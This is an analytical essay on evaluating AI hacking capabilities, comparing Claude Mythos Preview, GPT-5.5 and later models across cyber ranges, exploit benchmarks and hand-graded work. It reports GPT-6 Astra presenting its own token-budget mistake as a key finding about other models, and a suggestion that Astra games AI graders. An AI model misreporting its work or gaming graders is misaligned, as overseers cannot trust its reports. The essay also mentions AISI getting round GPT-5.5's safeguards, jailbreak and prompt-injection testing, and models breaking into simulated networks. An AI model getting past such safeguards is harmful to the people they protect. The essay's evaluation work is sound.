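AISI wrote on 30 April that GPT-5.5 had reached "a similar level of performance on our cyber evaluations", according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*. The Decoder adds that AISI considered the gap on expert tasks within the margin of error.

The qualification "on our cyber evaluations" soon disappeared. On the same day, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) summarized the result in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* by saying that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but that anyone could use it. Axios was more careful in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which gives both completion counts and describes GPT-5.5 as "nearly as good" at finding and exploiting software bugs. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival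 more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) repeated this and also mentioned the White House's debate about how to control such models.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, went further than AISI's evidence. He took similar scores to mean that GPT-5.5 was "as good as" Mythos, and he applied the result to finding vulnerabilities. AISI had tested whether the models could solve capture-the-flag puzzles and break into small simulated networks. Both tasks involve spotting weaknesses, but neither requires searching a large, well-maintained program for an unknown flaw, as Glasswing's partners were doing. Schneier posted this on the morning of 13 May, the day of AISI's retest.

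News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the tie. Axios reported it as bad news for defenders, because Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, and GPT-5.5 seemed to have arrived in a little over two weeks. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to be so cautious, or that it had restricted the model because it was short of computing power. The tie doesn't show which reading is right, since two equally capable models may both be dangerous or both be fairly harmless. GPT-5.5 also scored far higher in AISI's tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which never completed "The Last Ones".

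Some sceptics also argued, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview and that its public launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. But the public did not get the version of GPT-5.5 that AISI used to attack networks. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and offered a more permissive one only to vetted defenders. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious request it tried. Nobody knows how many attackers managed the same, and even if the two models were equal, a few weeks without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the danger of either.

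The dispute about hype began before GPT-5.5 came out. After AISI's first report, the journalist Quinn wrote that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" Mythos, because AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Other critics called the restricted release a publicity exercise. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI companies are more likely to play down their warnings than to inflate them. He thought that false claims about Mythos Preview would have backfired because the claims were easy to check, and that Anthropic would have got much more attention by releasing the model.

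Mowshowitz also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argued that Mythos was "tuned to particular things" and not a great advance towards general intelligence. Even if Marcus is right, that wouldn't weaken Anthropic's case for restricting access, which depended on the model's skill at hacking.

### The version that partners received

In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that estimates of what the best models can do may need to change when a developer updates an existing model, even without a new release.

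AISI first tested a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic had given to its partners. The retest used the partners' version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Epoch AI dates that version to 7 April, the day of the announcement. The partners had therefore been using the stronger model all along. The retest was still easy to misread as a sign that the model had improved since its launch, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it "appears to have gained new capabilities" in a month.

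On 11 June, Epoch AI published an analysis of all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the "April" version that Anthropic's partners received. In its view, people who had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

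Epoch AI compared the models on its combined scale of hacking benchmarks, called the Cyber-ECI after the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the scale have risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, so Epoch AI measured each model's lead in months ahead of that trend. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, when the trend was slightly higher, so the central estimates put it about three and a half months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

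Anyone who read Anthropic's system card closely could have suspected the problem in April. AISI's first post refers to the model only as Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had disclosed on 7 April that an outside tester assessed "an early snapshot" on cyber ranges. The card doesn't name the tester, but what it describes fits AISI's two ranges, a corporate network that only Mythos Preview had completed and an industrial one that even Mythos Preview couldn't complete. Anthropic also called the results a lower bound, but attributed this to the token limit rather than the model version.

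Like AISI, Microsoft tested an early version of Mythos. Microsoft (2026) reported that an "early snapshot" improved substantially on earlier models on CTI-REALM, its benchmark for writing rules that detect attacks. Ales Holecek, a Microsoft executive, described what seems to be the same test but wrote only that "we evaluated Mythos", without specifying the version, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities*.

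Some results outside hacking are also limited because they come from earlier versions of the model. In Anthropic's card, an early snapshot rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Anthropic also used an earlier version to compare the model with competitors' models on Petri, a public set of tests for misconduct. In both cases, Anthropic stated which version it had used.

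GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to have had the same problem. OpenAI says that it gave AISI a "representative launch checkpoint", as well as one that refused fewer hacking requests. "Representative" suggests a model close to the released one, though not necessarily identical. The April comparison was therefore between an early Anthropic model and a nearly final OpenAI one, and any bias from this favoured OpenAI.

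GPT-5.5's completions of "The Last Ones" rose from one to two to three out of ten in under three weeks. If AISI made new runs each time, chance could easily explain the rise, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time will often complete one, two or three runs out of ten. The model version could also have changed. In its text, AISI attributes the May result to GPT-5.5, but The Decoder captioned the accompanying chart as showing GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive version that OpenAI began offering to vetted defenders on 7 May.

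### What caused each tie

A ceiling can't explain the similar scores on "The Last Ones". Both models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average and failed to finish most of their attempts, so a better model could have scored much higher, and the newer checkpoint did. The expert tasks also left room for improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once in five attempts, so the effective ceiling is at least that high, and both models' average success rates were about 20 points lower. On both tests, the results depended heavily on which version of Mythos Preview AISI had.

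The tests were also too small to show that the models were equally capable. The early Mythos Preview completed 3 attempts in 10 and GPT-5.5 completed 2 in 10. A 90% interval for the difference, calculated with Newcombe's method because it suits small samples, runs from a 21-percentage-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 39-point lead for Mythos Preview. On the expert tasks, the margins in OpenAI's card imply an interval from about a 16-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 22-point lead for GPT-5.5, which a task-by-task comparison would narrow. But no government would regard two models as equivalent if one broke into a network 39 points more often, and the first interval includes that possibility. Even someone who had the right version in mind could not have claimed equivalence from these results.

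Both models scored zero on "Cooling Tower", as expected when a test is too hard for both. The newer checkpoint completed it three times, so the range now barely separates the April version from GPT-5.5.

On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the two models looked alike because the benchmark was saturated. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic wrote that the benchmark no longer gave enough information about the best models. Saturation was less obvious on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored only 83%, but faulty tasks may keep the highest achievable score not far above that.

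Epoch AI treats the April version as near the limit of both benchmarks, so testing a newer checkpoint wouldn't have helped. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that when the company released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what the model could do.

OpenAI's own tests had the same weakness. GPT-5.5 saturated the company's set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, so OpenAI did not run the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro on it. GPT-5.5 also succeeded at least once in 14 of 15 simulated network scenarios. Mythos Preview could have beaten GPT-5.5 by at most one scenario if OpenAI had been able to test it on the same set.

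AISI's retest used the right version of both models, but its six longest individual hacking tasks were saturated. Both models scored almost perfectly on them, so anyone who looked only at those tasks would still have found the models nearly equal.

Neither cause explains one near-tie well, the one on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of 11 long attack scenarios. OpenAI reported an average of 26% for GPT-5.5, and in June Anthropic published an average of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI lists. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from the different companies are comparable. Both scores are far below the ceiling, and Anthropic published its figure long after the April version existed, although Epoch AI's list doesn't specify the version. Eleven scenarios are too few to rule out a large difference, but the two models may also really have been similar at this kind of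 work.

### How well the correction holds up

The same standard of evidence should apply to the original tie and to the retest that some people accept as proof that Mythos Preview was better. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Both the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5, in AISI's latest figures, completed it in 3 of 10, so the same calculation compares the newer checkpoint with either one.

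Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine successes in 20 runs as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as six and three:

$$p = 2\times\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} = 2\times\frac{31{,}060}{167{,}960}\approx 0.37.$$

If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would turn up more than a third of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

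"Cooling Tower" adds some evidence. On that range alone, three completions against none gives a $p$ of about 0.21. Combining the two ranges, with each range's total held fixed, gives about 0.07. These values again apply to both comparisons, because Epoch AI records 0 of 10 for every other model. The combined result is suggestive but misses the usual threshold, and it concerns only two simulated networks.

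The Cyber-ECI alone doesn't establish whether the two models differ either. The intervals for their leads over the trend overlap between 3 and 5 months. Overlap doesn't rule out a difference, so it is better to estimate an interval for the difference directly. If the errors are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference between the leads runs from slightly below zero to about ten months. The real interval may be narrower, since an error in the trend line would affect both leads and largely cancel out.

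The index also isn't independent of AISI's tests, because it includes "The Last Ones" and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend comes from AISI's ranges, the exploit benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and a set of smart contracts that Anthropic assembled.

ExploitBench provides the strongest evidence for a real gap. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the benchmark's 41 browser vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. If the models were equally good, a split this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, even if they had no successes in common. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's designers checked the results. Cost is a more serious complication. The full Mythos Preview run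 cost about twelve times as much as GPT-5.5's, so the result shows a gap at roughly equal effort but not at equal expense.

OpenAI's own assessment of GPT-5.5, published before the ExploitBench results, is consistent with this. In its most open-ended test, the model spent days looking for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including browsers, and found credible leads but never turned one into a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgement in developing exploits, such as knowing which leads deserved more work, rather than breadth of search. OpenAI had some reason to emphasise the failures, because it was using this result to argue that GPT-5.5 fell short of its highest risk category. Still, a model with that weakness would probably do badly on ExploitBench.

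The correction's claim that the April version was better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits is well supported. Its claim that the early checkpoint caused the tie in AISI's tests has much less support, because almost the only public comparison of the two versions on the same tests comes from AISI's ranges, with 20 runs for each version.

The early version may already have been far ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits without AISI's tests showing it. AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses such as unpatched software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. A model needs persistence and planning to get through these ranges, but it seldom has to write a difficult new exploit. This would also explain the near-tie on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks. Anthropic could check by running the early checkpoint on ExploitBench. If the checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5, Epoch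 AI's explanation would be right. If it scored close to the April version, the choice of test would have mattered more than the choice of checkpoint.

### Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The sceptics have a good point about finding them, because Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well a model does this in source code. The evidence therefore comes from what happened when organisations used the model.

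Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times as high. The number of flaws an organisation finds depends on how much it searches as well as how good its tools are, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, while OpenAI had started a programme of its own. If organisations had done 3.6 times as much searching with older models, and the extra work had been as productive as before, the count would have risen just as much. Separating the two explanations would take a trial in which an older model and Mythos Preview search the same code on the same budget.

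The reports from Glasswing's partners don't fill that gap. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model didn't find entirely new classes of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but its statement also covered OpenAI's models. Anthropic also gave the partners free credits, so they aren't neutral, as Epoch AI warns.

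Sceptics often cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one new, low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives, though a commenter on Schneier's post counts one of the four as an ordinary bug. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found issues at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

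Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and seem to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That is reasonable, but curl has the same problem as a saturated benchmark. After years of audits and months of AI scanning, it may have so few flaws left that even a far better tool would find little. Nobody knows how many are left, so finding one new vulnerability could be a poor result or a nearly perfect one. The result is stronger evidence that the older tools were good than that Mythos Preview is no better than they were.

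The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Schneier goes further and calls a smaller, cheaper model "just as good", while noting that it needs more scaffolding from the person using it. That extra help could matter a lot, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and picking out the code may be the hardest part of the work. AISLE's result still makes it less likely that only Mythos Preview could have found those flaws, especially if defenders can run many cheap searches in parallel.

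XBOW, a company that tests software by attacking it, provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two models. On its benchmark of web application vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview found about 11 for every one it missed (roughly 92%) and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5 (roughly 88%), judging from the chart that The Decoder reproduces. XBOW praised Mythos Preview's precision, but it also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Schneier's headline may have been about right for a company with a fixed budget and a website to check, even though AISI's tests weren't good evidence for it.

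According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities are probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false positives it produced. This seems to be partly because the model is good at developing exploits, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Maintainers have fewer worthless reports to read as a result, which could matter more to a small volunteer project than a longer list of possible bugs.

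## How to tell models apart when a benchmark is saturated

ExploitBench provided the best evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but it can't show which of the newest models is ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September 2026, less than five months after GPT-5.5 came out, so no later model can score higher. Testers can instead write a harder test, pool many tests into one scale, compare the cost and reliability of each model's successes, or ask people to grade real work. These methods measure different things, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

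### Harder and newer tests

ExploitBench scores each attempt on a ladder of 16 capabilities that ends with arbitrary code execution. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities and gives credit only for code execution. The ladder helps while most models fail, because two models that never finish an exploit can still get different scores. Once models finish most of the exploits, a larger and harder set is more useful.

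ExploitGym still separates the models in OpenAI's September results. Astra scored 42.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. With 898 tasks, the standard error of Astra's lead over Sol is about two points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 12-point gap. The same table lists a score of 30.4% under Claude Fable 5.1, but a footnote attributes that score to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anyone who copied the table without its footnotes would credit the public model with hacking results it didn't produce.

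Testers can also keep a benchmark's format and replace its tasks, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent vulnerabilities. The new version has 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities from 13 Chrome releases between June and August 2026. A model has to achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version.

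Removing partial credit can't explain Astra's drop, because a perfect score on the ladder requires reaching the top step on every vulnerability. The remaining explanations are harder tasks and the loss of prior exposure. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow code execution under the test's constraints.

Sol's results offer a limited check on whether Astra relied on prior exposure. Sol fell from 78.5% on the old set to 5.5% on the new one, but OpenAI calls the lower score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. On an item response curve with a steepness of 1, a fall from 78.5% to 11.5% means the tasks became about 3.3 units harder for Sol. If they became harder for Astra by the same amount, its 39% on the new set implies that it should have scored about 95% on the old one. It scored 100%, which is close, so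 there is little sign that Astra relied on prior exposure more than Sol did.

This calculation is rough because Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit. If Sol's rate of full exploits was only 60%, Astra's expected score would fall to 88%, and its perfect result would look a little too good. The calculation also can't show how much both models benefited from prior exposure. To find out, OpenAI could test them on older vulnerabilities that experts find as hard to exploit as the new ones, in the same kind of browser release. If the models still did better on the older ones, exposure would be the likely reason.

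We do know that Astra's skill isn't all memory. During the test it discovered and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before.

The new set is also better for comparing models. Astra leads Sol by 27.5 points, using the less restricted run, and a stronger model has room to score higher than either. But because the set has only 20 vulnerabilities, the standard error of that lead could be as large as 13 points, however many times each model tried. The results therefore support the claim that Astra is better but don't show by how much. OpenAI's table also has no score on the new set for any other company's model, including Opus 5, which scored 70% on the original.

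New tests can be biased against current models, because people often make a test hard by choosing tasks that those models fail. Suppose two models, Heron and Kestrel, each solve 500 of 1,000 tasks, with 300 solved by both. If the tester keeps only the 500 tasks that Heron failed, Heron scores 0% and Kestrel 40%, although they did equally well on the full set. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 and Sol do badly on a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and says this is expected because the attackers designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Part of Astra's lead on that set may therefore come from how the attackers designed the prompts.

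Another option is to repair an old test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that its corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The repair made scores more accurate, but Astra saturated the hardest tier less than three months later.

### Combining benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark stays useful for long enough to compare models several years apart, and two new models may not have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which deals with both problems by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. They assume that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. In its simplest form,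 the model's expected score is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

This is the item response curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. On multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score for guessing instead of zero. Ho and colleagues fitted such curves to scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They didn't need to run new tests, and no model needed a score on every benchmark.

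The following example has three hypothetical models and two benchmarks. Osprey is an older model than Heron and Kestrel.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | 73% | 5% |
| Heron | 98% | 62% |
| Kestrel | 98% | 38% |

Let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 0, since only differences on the scale matter. The formula then rearranges to

$$C_m - D_b = \ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}}.$$

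Osprey's 73% on the easy benchmark puts its capability at 1.0. Its 5% on the hard benchmark puts it 2.9 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3.9. Heron's 62% on the hard benchmark puts it half a unit above that difficulty and Kestrel's 38% puts it half a unit below, so Heron's capability is about 4.4 and Kestrel's about 3.4. With these values, the formula predicts that Heron will score 98.8% on the easy benchmark and Kestrel 96.9%, both within about a point of their actual scores of 98%. In practice, a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

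The easy benchmark is still needed to place Osprey, but it is saturated for Heron and Kestrel and can't contribute much to comparing them. If Heron scored 99% on it instead of 98%, that score alone would imply a capability 0.7 units higher, while one extra point on the hard benchmark would add only 0.04 units. A scoring error or a few faulty tasks could easily move the score on the easy benchmark by a point.

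Without a score on the hard benchmark, Kestrel's estimated capability would depend entirely on its 98% on the easy one. The estimate would be 3.9, half a unit below Heron's instead of a whole unit, and a one-point error in the score could put it anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6. If 2% of the easy tasks were faulty, 98% would be the best possible score, and Kestrel's capability could also be anything above 4.6. A combined scale therefore separates two top models only if each has a score on a benchmark that is hard enough for it.

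Mislabelled versions are harder to notice once their scores are part of an index. Suppose Kestrel's 38% belongs to an early checkpoint, and the released model would have scored 62%. The calculation then puts the released Kestrel one unit too low, and the 98% on the easy benchmark doesn't reveal the error because it fits either position. A mistake in Osprey's score would affect the other models as well. If its score on the hard benchmark should have been 10%, correcting it in the step-by-step calculation above would make that benchmark about 0.7 units easier and move Heron and Kestrel down by the same amount.

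Such mistakes are easy to make when collecting published scores. The comparison scores in OpenAI's system cards for Astra and o3-mini may come from later versions of older models. The company's launch announcement adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its tables differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's ordinary chat.

A single capability score also hides what each model is good at. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model to write code.

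ECI estimates also change over time. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points higher than in Lee's analysis and a difference as large as Astra's earlier lead over Fable 5.1. A model's ECI can change even if the model doesn't, because new scores for it or for other models alter the fit. Two models should therefore be compared using estimates from the same date.

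Simpler indexes, which average the scores, depend even more visibly on the choice of tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice in a week in September. Neither model changed, but Fable 5.1's lead over Astra went from 66–61 to 57–55 and then to a tie at 53. Artificial Analysis had dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added new tests. Dropping GPQA Diamond can't have closed the gap, since Astra scores slightly higher on it than Fable in OpenAI's table, so Astra must have done better relative to Fable on the new tests.

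Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method also inherits most of the limits of its benchmarks. Developers can optimise models for particular tests, few tests resemble messy real work, and scores depend on how testers run the models. Pooling 40 benchmarks averages out errors that differ between them, but if most of the benchmarks reward the same narrow skill or omit the same important one, the index will too.

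### Cost, time and reliability

When two models succeed at every task, testers can still compare the resources each one used. The two newest models differ only in this respect on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. According to Help Net Security, its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it has to recover the administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research section.

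Unlike AISI's earlier range "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted attack route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers hadn't put there on purpose, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI thinks it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

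We can't tell from the success rates which Astra model is better, because even a perfect record in 11 or 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 77%. But the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

Some of the saving may come from OpenAI's lower prices. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If AISI's estimates use those prices, the newer model's median run would have cost about $210 at the old rates. That is still half the cost of its predecessor's median run, and this remaining difference reflects how the model works. Running time has a similar problem because it depends on how fast OpenAI's computers produce text.

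The difference in time is probably not due to chance, even with so few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median, so individual runs vary a lot. But if that is a typical fastest time among 12 runs, and both models' times vary in the same proportion, the gap between the medians is about three standard errors.

A setup mistake makes the result harder to interpret. Help Net Security quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The models began from "a position of assumed compromise", a phrase Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

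The mistake weakens the claim that these models can break into a hardened network from outside more than it weakens the comparison between them, since both had the same advantage. But it could have hidden even a large difference in how well the two Astras get past the edge of a network. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

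Like AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no security team to notice and respond to an attack. In a real network, a faster model might do worse if its approach set off more alarms. To compare the models as real intruders, an evaluator would need to measure how long each one takes and how often it gets caught.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Infobae reports that after a model solved the range the first time it was used, AISI warned that at this rate models might be able to beat new ranges before anyone finishes building them. The three models in the test all came out between July and November, so a range that takes five months to build has to be hard enough for models that don't yet exist when work begins.

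Measuring how reliably models succeed can also help tell them apart when a benchmark is saturated. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts. It solved 88.0% on the first attempt, which leaves 12 points for improvement. Irregular found a larger gap on CyScenarioBench, where Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios but in only 59% of attempts on average.

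Pass^k, which counts a question only if the model succeeds in every attempt, leaves still more room below a perfect score. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was correct in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions, according to IBTimes UK.

Near the ceiling, it also helps to compare failure rates instead of success rates. On one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four points cut failures by a factor of about 18. Measuring a failure rate this low requires thousands of trials and a grader that makes even fewer mistakes than the model.

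Cost comparisons depend on the effort setting testers choose for each model. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with 122 tasks, at about 5% of the cost. With so few tasks, the standard error of the lead could be as large as six points, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better. The twentyfold difference in cost is much harder to explain by chance, but OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum effort and Astra at a lower setting called "xhigh". Mowshowitz suggests that there was no good reason to set Fable that high. He notes that on Artificial Analysis's index, Fable leads at maximum effort and ties with the other top models at 62 when set to "xhigh". As with token budgets, a fairer comparison would cover several settings.

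Nine of Fable's tasks on Agents' Last Exam don't count towards its score because a fallback model handled them. Full marks on all nine could have closed the gap with the higher-scoring model only if Fable scored below about 25% on the rest. Excluding the fallback model's results therefore probably didn't change which model was ahead.

### Grading real work by hand

All the results so far come from tasks with a clear definition of success. Much professional work doesn't have one, and Epoch AI has tried to measure how well models do that kind of work by giving them some of its own tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results with a rubric listing what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100%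 would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

In that round, published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The next round, in November, separated their successors, which roughly tie at the top of the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task.

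The errors people found help explain how this can happen. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Every step of the code could have worked as intended, and an automatic check that the program ran would have passed it. Fable 5.1 also showed poor judgement when it put so much information into a chart that nothing in it was clear.

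Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks because those are easier to grade. Two models could therefore tie on an index but differ greatly on work that needs judgement.

Grading by other AI models could also contribute. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, benchmarks with AI graders would overrate it relative to Fable. Epoch AI could test this with little extra work by giving an AI grader the same rubric and the same work, and checking whether the 17-point gap shrinks.

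Human grading depends partly on taste. Epoch AI's staff wrote its tasks and standards, so the score partly measures how well a model's work fits that organisation's preferences. That helps Epoch AI choose a model, but another employer might weigh the same faults differently. Two graders can also disagree about whether a chart is too crowded. Having several people grade each piece without knowing which model produced it would show how much of the gap between models depends on the grader.

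The small number of tasks is another problem. If the November round also used 11 tasks, a 17-point average gap is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks is less than about 25 points. It could well be higher, because models perform unevenly across tasks. One task that Fable did very well and Astra did badly could account for much of the difference.

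More tasks would help, but people have to grade every result. Six models doing 11 tasks each produce 66 pieces of work. Halving the standard error would take 44 tasks and 264 pieces of work, and some of these, such as research plans, take a long time to judge properly. This is the main reason hand grading can't simply replace automatic benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues warn that a rubric score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the model may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the study if a person had submitted it.

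On other tests of professional work, scores depend heavily on whether partial success counts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 has the highest rubric score on AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks draw on thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index is similarly strict about freelance projects. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the share that is at least as good. Strict scores are more useful to an employer deciding what to delegate, but they can't separate models that all score near zero. Rubric scores can still separate those models because they give credit for partial success.

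The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the scoring. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, even though they found the model bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth their price, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Their ranking doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, because a model can be better at valuing a company or designing a chip and worse at planning a research project or laying out a graph.

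### Choosing a method

The methods suit different questions, and the answers wear out at different speeds.

| Method | Question it answers | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or newer tests | Which model can solve problems of this kind that are too hard for older models? | Months |
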